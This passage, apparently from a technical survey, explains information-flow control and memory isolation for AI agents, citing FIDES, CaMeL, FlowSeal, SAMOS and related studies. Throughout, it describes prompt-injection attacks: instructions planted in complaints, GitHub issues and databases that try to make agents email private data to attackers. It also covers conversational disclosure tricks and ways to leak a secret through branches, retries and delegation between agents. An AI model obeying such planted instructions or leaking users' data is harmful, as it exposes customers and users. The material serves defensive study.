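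## Can tracking the sensitivity of data through a task prevent leaks?

An allowlist limits where an agent can send data but not which data it sends, so it wouldn't have kept the customer's phone number out of the email to the kettle's manufacturer. *Information-flow control* limits both. The software labels data as it enters the agent's context, keeps the labels attached as the agent combines and rewrites the data, and checks them before each tool call.

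### Labels and the join rule

The mathematics dates from the 1970s. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it to agents by giving every piece of data two labels:

- **Integrity** is *trusted* (T) or *untrusted* (U). Data is untrusted if an attacker could have written it.
- **Confidentiality** is *public* (L, for low) or *secret* (H, for high).

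When an agent combines data, the result gets the more restrictive label of each kind, an operation called the *join* and written ⊔. Joining trusted and untrusted data gives untrusted data, and joining public and secret data gives secret data.

Nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context influenced a model's output, so the software gives each output a sensitivity label that combines the restrictions on everything in the context. A summary of a secret email is therefore still labeled secret, even if it shares no words with the original.

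Before each tool call, the software compares the labels with a policy. Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules:

- **Trusted action:** the agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if everything that went into the call is trusted.
- **Permitted flow:** the agent may send data through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel may read the data.

"Secret" is often too crude for the permitted-flow rule, so a label can instead list the permitted readers. If Ann, Bea and Carl may read one document and Bea, Carl and Dev may read another, only two people may read a text that draws on both:

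{Ann, Bea, Carl} ∩ {Bea, Carl, Dev} = {Bea, Carl}.

The permitted-flow rule doesn't stop a planted instruction from triggering a call, but it limits what the call can reveal. The trusted-action rule alone still allows an agent to send out secrets, but only when no untrusted text could have prompted it to, so the user probably wanted them sent. Requiring a call to pass both rules gives the strongest protection.

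### One session with three entries

*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system for agents and gives an example of how the join affects a session. Suppose the session belongs to the shop's manager.

| Entry | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| Her preference for short replies | Trusted | Public |
| A private email from her accountant | Trusted | Secret |
| An excerpt from a web page about kettle prices | Untrusted | Public |

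The label for the whole session is

(T, L) ⊔ (T, H) ⊔ (U, L) = (U, H).

The session is now labeled both untrusted and secret, although no single entry is both. If the manager then asks the agent to thank a supplier, the software blocks the email, even though the email needs only her preference for short replies. The label can't become less restrictive during a session, so long sessions will often end up both untrusted and secret.

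AgentKernel instead labels each item that the agent might save to memory. The software splits the session into passages whose origins it knows, picks out possible items, and determines which passages support each one. It then searches for the least restrictive label under which the item remains valid. The manager's preference stays trusted and public, so the agent can use it anywhere. The agent can still discuss the accountant's email with people who are allowed to read it, and can quote kettle prices in a public reply. This helps only if the agent later works from some of the saved items without the others.

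Zou and colleagues acknowledge that labeling each item separately is less secure than using a single label for the session. An attacker can write text that blurs where one passage ends and the next begins, so an item may get too lenient a label. The researchers accept this risk because AgentKernel also restricts what tools can do. The paper contributes a design and a security analysis rather than experiments, so it isn't clear how much more work agents could do with these labels.

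### FIDES hides untrusted text from the planner

FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, is designed to keep the context trusted from the start. Suppose the manager asks the agent to summarise the day's complaints and send the summary to her deputy.

1. Her request is trusted, so the context starts as trusted.
2. The model calls the tool that reads complaints. The software labels the complaints untrusted. Adding them to the context would make it untrusted too, so the software stores them in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name.
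3. The model asks a second, isolated model to summarise the variable's contents. The isolated model has no tools. The software stores its summary in another untrusted variable.
4. The main model produces a call to email the deputy, with the name of the summary's variable as the body.
5. The software replaces the name with the summary and checks the labels. The choice of tool and the recipient came from a trusted context, the policy allows an untrusted body, and the deputy may read complaints, so the email goes out.

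An instruction hidden in a complaint could make the isolated model write a useless summary, but it couldn't make the agent email the attacker, because the model that chooses the tool calls never receives the instruction.

Some tasks can't work this way because the main model has to learn something from the complaints, such as when the manager asks the agent to create a calendar event only if a complaint requests a meeting. FIDES can restrict the isolated model to answering "yes" or "no", or to picking from a fixed list, and then show the answer to the main model. A yes-or-no answer is too short to contain an instruction, so the policy may allow the agent to act on it.

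Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in 2025 on AgentDojo, the same set of simulated tasks that other researchers used to test Progent. The table gives their results with GPT-4o. The last four columns show the share of tasks completed without an attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
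| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES without label checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The checks stopped the attacks, and hiding text let the agent complete some of the tasks that the checks had blocked. FIDES completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four groups, compared with 42% for a basic agent that also had label checks. This is the 8% improvement reported in the paper. The ordinary agent without checks averaged 84%, so protection reduced task completion by about 34 percentage points. With OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, the advantage over the basic agent rose to 16%, and FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

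AgentDojo's scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with checks. Costa and colleagues read these cases and excluded them. Their exclusions across all agents included calls that the software had blocked, altered text that didn't change the agent's actions, and Slack messages that the policy allowed. The resulting count of zero means that no attack broke the policy, though some may still have had an effect.

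### CaMeL writes the plan before it reads the data

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published CaMeL in 2025. It also uses two models, but the main model writes the whole plan as a program before the agent reads any untrusted data. For the manager's request, the program might be:

```
complaints = read_complaints(day="today")
summary = isolated_model("Summarise these", complaints)
send_email(to=deputy, body=summary)
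```

1. The main model writes this program from the request and the descriptions of the tools.
2. A separate interpreter runs it. The complaints go into a variable that the main model never reads.
3. The isolated model, again without tools, turns the complaints into a summary.
4. The interpreter tracks which data each value came from. Before it sends the email, it checks a policy, which might forbid emailing private data to someone who may not read it.

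*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting property *control-flow integrity*. The complaints can affect which branch of an "if" statement the interpreter takes, but they can't add a tool call to the program. An attacker can still influence the summary, so CaMeL checks data as well as fixing the plan.

The checks on data reduce task completion here too. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning them on halved the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks that CaMeL completed. Banking is a difficult case because in 44% of its tasks, by Costa and colleagues' count, the right action depends on what the agent reads, compared with 5% of workspace tasks. Garby and colleagues also built their own agent, Randori, whose checks are always on. It completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without checks, and resisted all but two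 of 1,296 attacks.

#### When several agents each use CaMeL

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent delegates work to another. They asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all job applicants. A second agent fetched the applicants' data from a database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. A third agent sent messages. All three used CaMeL and ran on GPT-5.2.

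The database agent and the coordinator kept the planted text in variables, so it didn't change their programs. But the coordinator then pasted its summary into the request it sent to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated everything in that request as coming from its user, so its main model read the planted instruction and added an email to its program.

The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In tests with five models on MultiAgentDojo, the same researchers' extension of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The agents completed fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, but the loss was modest for the strongest models. These tests used no policies on data, so they measure only the benefit of setting the plan in advance.

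### Checks that leave the agent's planning alone

Companies that can't redesign an agent can place the check between the agent and its tools. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) describes SAMOS, a gateway that intercepts every call an agent makes through MCP, the standard for connecting agents to other software. SAMOS labels tools rather than data, giving each tool a high or low confidentiality level for what it reads and another for what it writes. The gateway also tracks one level for the whole session.

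Ntousakis tested SAMOS on a published attack against the GitHub connector:

1. A programmer asks the agent to deal with the reported issues in a public repository.
2. The agent reads the issues, and the gateway marks the session as low.
3. An instruction in one issue tells the agent to read the programmer's other repositories and publish what it finds.
4. The agent tries to open a private repository. The gateway blocks the call, because the session already contains public material.

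SAMOS stopped the attack, and Ntousakis reports that the connector otherwise kept working. This was a single case study that did not measure the rate of attacks or completed tasks. SAMOS's rule is also stricter than the permitted-flow rule, under which the agent could read the private code but not publish it. SAMOS would presumably also block a programmer who wanted to consult private code while answering a public issue.

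*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) introduces three attacks in which someone talks an agent into disclosing data without planting any instructions. In the first, the attacker shares a page and asks the agent to fill in its section. In the second, the attacker asks the agent to clean up a list of true and invented facts about someone, and the entries the agent keeps reveal which facts are true. In the third, the attacker asks by email for a one-word reply and uses a shared page to ask for the details.

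Their system, FlowSeal, works as follows:

1. The software registers sensitive records with their owners and permitted recipients, which it can take from information such as a document's sharing settings.
2. An interceptor outside the model notes which of these records the agent reads.
3. When the agent tries to write or share something, the interceptor looks up the recipient. It allows trusted recipients and refuses blocked ones.
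4. If the recipient is unknown, a separate model compares the proposed text with the records and answers "SAFE" or "BLOCKED".
5. If the answer is "BLOCKED", the agent can ask the data's owner for consent.

The researchers ran each attack three times in 105 scenarios, using DeepSeek-V3.2. The table shows the share of sensitive items that leaked. The baseline is a strict prompt that told the agent to verify identities and obtain consent in a fixed order.

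| Attack | Strict prompt | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in a shared page | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Clean up a list | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Ask through two channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

Under earlier attacks, the leak rate with the strict prompt had been only 1.9% to 3.0%. The prompt told the agent to start its checks when someone requested information, but the agent didn't recognise filling in a page as such a request. FlowSeal's interceptor runs on every call, so it doesn't depend on the agent recognising a request.

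FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 44.7% for the strict prompt and 75.9% for the best of the other prompts. In a smaller test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the clean-up attack leaked 34.7% of items under a different defence and none under FlowSeal. FlowSeal raised the average cost of a run from $0.092 to $0.109 and the running time by 37%.

FIDES checks its policies in ordinary software, so Shim and colleagues seem to be mistaken in criticising it for leaving enforcement to the model. FIDES and FlowSeal address different attackers. FIDES is designed for a trustworthy user working with documents that may not be trustworthy. FlowSeal is designed for cases where the person writing to the agent may be hostile, and it leaves planted instructions to other defences.

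### What is guaranteed

In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, Bhattarai and Vu (2026) argue that only a reference monitor can guarantee that a forbidden call never runs, however well the model is trained. A reference monitor is a fixed check outside the model that covers every call.

The four systems offer different guarantees, and each depends on its own assumptions.

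| System | What it prevents | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES | A tool call whose content carries secret data to someone who may not read it | The labels and policies are right, and the user and tool descriptions are trustworthy |
| CaMeL | Untrusted text adding a tool call to the plan | The request is trustworthy and contains no text from another agent's untrusted data |
| FlowSeal | A write that passes protected information to an unauthorised recipient | The separate model never wrongly answers "SAFE", and the tools are honest |
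| SAMOS | A call that breaks the rule for the session's level | The tools are honest and correctly labelled, and every call goes through the gateway |

Costa and colleagues state the FIDES guarantee precisely. Let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be two versions of the stored data that differ only in their secrets, and let *g* be the effect of one particular sequence of tool calls. Then

*d*₁ ≈ *d*₂ implies *g*(*d*₁) ≈ *g*(*d*₂),

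where ≈ means that the two versions are the same in everything public. If the agent makes the same calls in both cases, an outsider who sees the public results can't tell which secrets were stored. This property is called *explicit secrecy*.

The guarantee doesn't protect the address in order 4418. The stranger who asks for it is the agent's user, whom FIDES treats as trusted, and by default FIDES checks tool calls but not the reply. A developer can extend the check to replies, and should if the display loads images from outside sites, as Copilot's did in the EchoLeak attack.

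The policies can also be too narrow. *CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that CaMeL has no natural way to express a rule about a whole run, such as a requirement that something eventually happen. Costa and colleagues say that FIDES could keep a history of calls and check rules against it.

### Who assigns the labels?

These checks depend on accurate labels. Costa and colleagues infer who may read an email from its sender and recipients, though they acknowledge that someone may have shared it more widely. Shim and colleagues argue that most of the information needed for labels already exists, since documents have sharing settings and emails have senders. But those settings may be wrong, and a note the agent writes has no sharing settings unless the software adds them.

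Ntousakis considers labelling individual data items hard at scale, so developers using SAMOS instead label each tool once by hand. But one GitHub tool can read both public and private files, so its developer would have to split it in two or make it report the level of each file. Ntousakis names manual labelling and the limit of two levels as the design's main weaknesses.

The AgentDojo results for FIDES also depended on unusually good labels. The researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but a company can't know in advance which fields an attacker will use. If the shop marked customers' delivery notes as trusted because they are usually harmless, an attacker could put an instruction in a note and FIDES would show it to the main model.

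### How much legitimate work do the checks block?

Costa and colleagues examined the tasks that FIDES failed with GPT-4o and found that most of the failures were by design. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also what an attacker wants the agent to do. The software can't use the label to tell a genuine bill from a forged one, because both come from outside.

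The model caused other failures by mixing up variable names or by fetching untrusted data it didn't need, which made the context untrusted and blocked later calls. Better models should make fewer of these mistakes. With label checks turned off, FIDES running on o1 completed only 6.3% fewer tasks than an ordinary agent, and the gap for multi-CaMeL also shrank as models improved. Costa and colleagues suggest telling the model about labels and policies so that it can look for a plan the software will allow.

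FlowSeal can prevent sharing that the owner would approve. Shim and colleagues changed their scenarios so that the request was legitimate and the data's owner would consent if asked. Agents with FlowSeal disclosed the requested records in 32.7% of cases, compared with 61% to 86% under four prompt-based defences. They also asked for consent less often. For the shop, this could stop a courier from getting an address the customer would have shared.

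### Releasing secret data on purpose

A system that never releases anything derived from a secret isn't much use, since even the message "your parcel has shipped" comes from a private order. Designers therefore allow exceptions, called *declassification*.

FlowSeal's exception is the separate model that answers "SAFE" or "BLOCKED", and its results depend heavily on that model. When the researchers made it always answer "BLOCKED", the agents completed none of the harmless tasks, and when it always answered "SAFE", the shared-page attack leaked 24.9% of sensitive items. The interceptor guarantees that the check runs, but a language model still decides whether the text is safe. Shim and colleagues argue that this model has a narrow job and doesn't read the attacker's conversation. It still makes mistakes, especially with paraphrases.

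FIDES can make an exception for short answers, because a yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit. But 30 well-chosen yes-or-no questions could be enough to identify a Social Security number, so a policy that allows such answers also needs to limit how many the agent can release. The AgentDojo tests didn't use this feature, so they don't show how safe it is.

Garby and colleagues object that exceptions of this kind are hard to audit, because a reviewer can't tell an intended release from a leak that looks like one. Their programming language requires an explicit command wherever a program changes a label. They prove that a command to trust some data doesn't also make its secrets public. A person still has to decide whether each command is justified.

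### Timing and the choice of action

Explicit secrecy covers what the calls contain but not which calls the agent makes. Suppose the shop's agent asks for proof of identity only when a customer's record has a secret high-risk flag. The request doesn't mention the flag, but a customer who knows the policy can guess that she has been flagged. Costa and colleagues also exclude timing and the size of network messages, both of which can reveal what an agent is doing.

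They considered a stronger guarantee, *noninterference*, which also covers the choice of calls, but thought it would ban nearly every publicly visible call after the agent had read a secret. They chose explicit secrecy as a practical compromise, as did the designers of some earlier systems for phones and web browsers.

CaMeL tries to track secrets that affect the choice of action, but Garby and colleagues found gaps. In one example, a program begins with two public values, *check* and *rich*, both set to "yes":

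1. If the account balance is above a threshold, set *check* to "no".
2. If *check* is "yes", set *rich* to "no".
3. If *rich* is "yes", send an email to the attacker.

When the balance is high, the program changes *check*, labels it secret, and skips the instruction in step 2. CaMeL labels only the assignments that run, so *rich* stays public and the email goes out. When the balance is low, *rich* becomes "no" and the program sends nothing. The attacker learns whether the balance is high even though the email doesn't mention it.

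Tracking also doesn't cover the code around the interpreter, which retries failed programs. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so a program that keeps retrying could extract the secret one bit at a time.

Both leaks need an unusual program, and an attacker who can't influence CaMeL's plan would struggle to get one written. But Garby and colleagues showed that the stronger guarantee is possible, with a computer-checked proof of a form of noninterference for every program in their language, including those written by a model. This guarantee still lets a program leak information by whether it finishes. Randori's results suggest that enforcing such a guarantee needn't make an agent useless, at least for banking tasks.

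### Permitted recipients who receive too much

Reader labels could have stopped the email to the kettle's manufacturer. Suppose the shop may share a kettle's model number with the manufacturer and the courier, but may share the customer's phone number only with the courier. An email that contains both gets the join of the two labels:

{manufacturer, courier} ∩ {courier} = {courier}.

The manufacturer isn't in the result, so the software blocks the email.

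For this to work, the shop has to label each field of an order separately, and the lookup tool has to keep the phone number out of the agent's context. Otherwise, everything the agent writes afterwards gets the phone number's label, and the software blocks even an email that contains only the model number. FIDES can label fields separately and hide the restricted ones, although its tests hid only untrusted data.

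The right label may also depend on the task, because the manufacturer needs the customer's address only when it is sending a replacement. A fixed list of readers can't express this condition, so the shop would need a policy for each purpose.

Even correct labels don't limit a recipient to the data it needs. Bhattarai and Vu say that their approach prevents forbidden actions but not harm done through permitted ones. If the manufacturer may read the model numbers of its own products, the check will let the agent send it a list of everything the customer has ever bought from that brand.

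## How can memory and sessions be kept apart?

The kitchenware shop's agent told a man about a customer who had left her husband because the software had saved her story with no owner, kept it among everyone's notes and retrieved it for a stranger. Software can keep customers apart at five points:

1. When it writes a note, it records whose note it is, where the text came from and when it expires.
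2. It stores the note in a partition that holds only that customer's notes.
3. When it searches memory, it considers only notes that belong to the logged-in customer.
4. Before it adds a note to the context, it checks the owner again.
5. When the session ends, it clears the working state, such as temporary files and unfinished plans.

### Three ways to block the same leak

*MemLeak* (2026), by Priyanka Mudgal and colleagues, compared partitions, filters and a check on the retrieved text. The paper, which Lin and colleagues summarise in their survey of memory security, traced a leak to pooled retrieval, in which one search covers every user's entries. In the shop, the software compared the meaning of the man's question with every stored note, regardless of who was asking, and the woman's note was a close match.

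In experiments with synthetic users, each of three controls could block this path on its own.

| Control | What happens to the woman's note when the man asks |
|---|---|
| A partitioned store | The search doesn't cover it |
| A filter on ownership metadata | The search covers the pooled store but leaves her note out |
| An ownership check on the returned context | The search returns her note, and the software removes it before the model receives it |

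The survey includes no leak rates for these experiments, and tests on synthetic users can't measure how often real services make this mistake. The three controls differ mainly in how they fail, but ordinary software can enforce all of them without relying on the model's judgement, so the result is still plausible.

### How partitions and filters fail

Lin and colleagues state the requirement for retrieval formally. If *M* is the memory and *R* is what a search returns for a query *q* from a person π, then

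*R*(*q*, π, *M*) ⊆ {*m* ∈ *M* : π ∈ scope(*m*)},

meaning that the search returns only entries that this person may currently read.

With a filter, every search has to apply this rule. Hindsight's *Per-User Memory for AI Products* (2026) warns that a shared store leaks as soon as a developer forgets the filter or gets it wrong, whereas no query crosses the boundary between separate stores. Hindsight sells memory software built around separate stores, but independent evidence supports its warning. The memory product AgentMemory failed the test of isolation between users in *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026). Someone later reported that its shared search function did not filter entries by the agent they belonged to.

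It also matters whether the software filters notes by owner before or after it searches them. If it picks the five closest notes from everyone's memory and then removes other people's, the customer may be left with none. The stress test by So and colleagues that showed agents using other people's logins also tried pooled memory in a simulated shop. In 86 of 115 tasks, the five closest notes included another customer's record. The agent completed about as many tasks as it did without memory and accessed other customers' data no more often, so a test that checked only its actions would have missed the exposure.

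Someone who guesses a stored entry's ID might be able to approve, merge or delete it directly, without going through search. *memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for memory operations, describes a fix that checks the owning agent's ID along with the entry's ID. If the check fails, the software gives the same error whatever the reason, so the error doesn't help an attacker. But everyone who manages entries through the software's interface shares one access token, so it still can't keep one operator away from another's agents.

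Amazon Web Services (AWS) documents a design that combines several of these controls. It tells developers to divide agent memory into *namespaces*, which are named partitions, and to give each agent a role that can read only the namespaces it needs. The agent's code should also restrict its searches to those namespaces, so that a mistake in one layer doesn't expose everything. A role for each agent wouldn't be enough for the kitchenware shop, because one agent serves every customer. Its role would have to cover every customer's namespace, so the software would still have to choose the right one from the customer's login.

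### Checking everyone who can see the answer

An ownership filter can let through a note that belongs to the person asking but not to the other people in the conversation. Suppose the manager tells the agent privately about a pay dispute, then asks it about staffing in a channel that her deputy also reads. The note about the dispute is hers, so the filter allows it, and the agent might mention the dispute where the deputy can read it.

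*Authorization Before Context* (2026) proposes a check that covers this case. The software saves each fact *F* with its audience, Aud(*F*), the people who were present when the agent recorded it. Before it builds the context for a conversation *C*, it looks up the current viewers, *V*(*C*), and admits the fact only if

*V*(*C*) ⊆ Aud(*F*).

Here the viewers are the manager and the deputy, but the note's audience is only the manager, so the software leaves the note out. If the software can't tell who is watching, it uses only public facts.

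Under this rule, if a third person joins a channel, the agent can no longer use anything it recorded there when only two people were present, unless the software treats that information as public. The check protects only confidentiality, so a planted instruction can still reach anyone who was in its original audience.

### Controlling what the software writes

All of these checks depend on the details the software saves with each entry. Lin and colleagues require every entry to have an authenticated source, and the software to check that the source is allowed to write to that memory. If the agent reads a web page and saves a line from it, the entry should record the page as its source, not the user who asked for a summary. The software also has to keep the recorded source when an entry is rewritten, because a summary can make an outsider's claim look like the agent's own knowledge.

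The owner's name should come from the logged-in account, as the login tests by So and colleagues showed.

An expiry date on memory entries limits how long a mistake can last. Lin and colleagues warn that without one, sensitive entries can accumulate indefinitely. Keeping only the most recently used entries is a poor substitute, because a planted entry that the agent keeps retrieving will survive while legitimate ones disappear.

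The software also needs a safe default for entries whose sharing policy is missing or malformed. In *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (2026), such entries are private. An agent can read an entry only if it owns that entry or the entry is explicitly marked as shared. Because this rule separates agents, it wouldn't separate customers who all use the same agent.

### Resetting the agent after each run

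ElBendary (2026), in *Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening*, proposes starting every run from a clean state and checking what the agent wants to keep. The paper's example is an agent that screens job applications, where one run covers one candidate:

1. The software gives the run a unique ID and logs what the agent does.
2. When the run ends or fails, the agent submits the plan it followed, without the candidate's data.
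3. A separate verifier compares the plan with the log. The verifier is ordinary software, so nobody can talk it into accepting a false plan.
4. If they match, the software adds the plan to the agent's long-term memory. Otherwise it discards the plan.
5. The software resets the agent to its last known good state, so the next run starts without the working memory of this one.

ElBendary argues that nothing can then pass from one candidate's run to the next through working memory, and nothing can enter long-term memory unchecked. The argument depends on a correct reset and tamper-proof logs. ElBendary presents it as reasoning about the design, not as a formal proof, and illustrates it with the screening example but reports no field test.

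The reset is more convincing than the comparison of plan and log. A match between the two shows that the agent did what it reported, but not that it should have. If a planted instruction made the agent email an application to an outsider, a plan that accurately listed the email would match the log. ElBendary acknowledges that this protection depends on other parts of the architecture preventing the bad action.

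### Separation below the memory store

A company can partition its agent's memory perfectly and still leak data through the software underneath. Some companies save money with a *semantic cache*, which stores the model's answers and reuses one when a new question is similar enough. If one customer asks "Where's my parcel?" and another asks the same thing a minute later, the second may get the first customer's answer, including her address. A personal blog post, tianpan.co's *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests* (2026), recommends making the customer's identity part of every cache key, the value that the software uses to find a stored answer:

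- unsafe key: (question);
- safer key: (customer, question).

The post also advises developers to look for caches that a framework added without their knowledge. With the safer key, the shop can't reuse one customer's answer for another, even to a question about opening hours, so it might keep a second cache for answers that contain no customer data.

Connection pools also need an ownership check, like the one OpenAI added after the ChatGPT fault of March 2023. The check works even if another bug mixes up the connections.

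The software that runs the model may also cache the model's intermediate calculations on a piece of text, called *key-value states*, and reuse them to save computation. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a security survey, warns that sensitive data can persist in these states and reach a later user. It calls for hardware to isolate each customer's memory and for software to clear the context between sessions. Inspecting the visible text may not reveal the problem. Lin and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model made different decisions from the same text depending on whether it reused the stored states or recalculated them, because the stored states carried information from their original context.

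Session transcripts should also be separate from long-term memory, since most of what a customer types isn't meant to outlast the conversation. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, stores each conversation's state separately from memory shared across conversations, according to AAIF's *Agent memory*. Claude Code and OpenClaw keep lasting notes in files. A file doesn't filter notes by owner, so if several people use such an agent, each needs a separate folder or container that the others' sessions can't open. Temporary files need the same separation, and the software should delete them along with the session's sandbox.

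### Teams that want to share

People don't always want complete separation. A team may use an agent so that one member can benefit from what another has taught it. Bhattarai and Vu give the example of a research group whose agent saves useful methods in a shared "playbook". If a colleague asks what the group is working on, one member's crystallography settings could reveal an unpublished line of research, even though the agent saved them only to do its job better.

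One solution, used in *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), is to give each user a separate agent. The agents pool their experience of how to do tasks, but not their users' preferences. In the shop, every customer could benefit from what the agent learned about tracking a lost parcel, while "a set means twelve" would apply only to the restaurant owner. Separating general methods from personal details is difficult, as it was with the saved database code in the tests by Yang and colleagues.

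A company also can't rely on a fixed list of private topics. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) uses survey responses to decide what each simulated user considers private, so the same kind of fact can be private for one person and not for another. The test places private facts in ordinary-looking files, such as a half-finished loan application called "form.txt", and checks whether they end up in the user's own memory or someone else's.

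#### Entries computed from private data

An entry in shared memory can reveal private data without containing it. Suppose a finance department's agent uses customers' incomes to make a list of "high-value customers" and saves the list there. The marketing department isn't allowed to see incomes, but the list doesn't mention any, so a check of the entry's content would let marketing read it.

*Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (2026) describes software that instead checks which database columns an entry came from. In tests on two simulated company databases, this eliminated the leaks that occurred when the software checked only the content. The share of requests that could reuse a stored result fell from 95.8% to 82.6% on one database and to 81.5% on the other. An agent with no memory also leaked nothing, but it had to redo all the work. Losing about a seventh of the reuse seems reasonable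 where the data includes incomes and Social Security numbers.

#### Permissions that change

The list of people who may read a memory entry has to stay current. Lin and colleagues describe a project agent that uses a restricted configuration file to write handover notes for a collaborator. If she loses access to the file, the next note should leave the configuration out. If she later regains access, the agent shouldn't keep refusing because it remembers having refused before. Lin and colleagues propose testing both cases.

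Tests should also count what the agent wrongly withholds. *GateMem* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for assistants shared in places such as hospitals, workplaces and households. The benchmark checks permitted use of memory as well as access violations, so an agent can't get a perfect score by refusing everyone.

#### One person's separate concerns

Even one person's memory may need to be divided by topic, since a note about someone's health rarely belongs in a work email. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) tested this on six models. Dividing memory into fixed topics reduced leakage between topics by 5.7% on average, but models failed to use a helpful memory more often, with the failure rate rising from 23.3% to 24.4%. Adjusting the divisions dynamically reduced leakage by 8.8% and lowered the failure rate to 20.7%. The improvements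 are modest, and the method works best when both the memory and the request clearly belong to one topic.

### Deleting a memory and its copies

If the customer asks the shop to forget her separation, deleting her note may not be enough, because the software may already have copied the story into a summary, a search index, a log or another agent's memory. Lin and colleagues warn that the information can reappear from any of these. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) audited five commercial agents, running 732 conversations with each. Deleting the whole memory greatly reduced leakage, but all five still disclosed something afterwards.

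Wang and Zhang's *MemLeak* (2026), a different study from Mudgal's of the same name, helps explain why. They invented 113 people with 20 facts each and asked memory systems to forget half of those facts. Direct questions recovered less than 1% of the facts to be forgotten when a system deleted the stored text, but 17.0% when it kept everything and only told the model not to use them.

A model could recover much more of the deleted information from related data that the systems had kept: 18.3% of the deleted facts from other text, and 12.0% from photographs attached to other facts. For example, one person deleted a preference for diving in warm tropical waters, but the remaining pictures included a dive watch, a coral reef and a tropical coastline. Finding and deleting related pictures too reduced recovery from images to 2.0%, but also removed 21.0% of the pictures meant to be kept.

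This test is demanding because it counts anything a model can infer from the person's remaining data as a failure to forget. Passing it could mean deleting other data that some users would rather keep, such as holiday photographs. A summary that repeats the deleted fact is a clearer failure, and software can prevent it by recording which entries each summary came from.

Lin and colleagues describe LinEra, a system that uses encryption so that when a user deletes an entry, everything derived from it becomes unreadable, even to someone who later steals the store and its current keys. Deletion erases more when the software summarises more text at once. Deleting 1% of the conversation turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories when each summary covered a whole session, but 3.8% when each covered four turns. With whole-session summaries, the agent's score for answering questions from memory fell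 from 27.8 to 13.8 before the software rebuilt any of them. With four-turn summaries, it fell from 31.8 to 30.7.

Restoring a backup can also undo a deletion. If the shop restores last week's memory after an attack, the woman's deleted note comes back with it. Lin and colleagues therefore require the software to apply every deletion and permission change made since the backup to the restored copy before the agent uses it.
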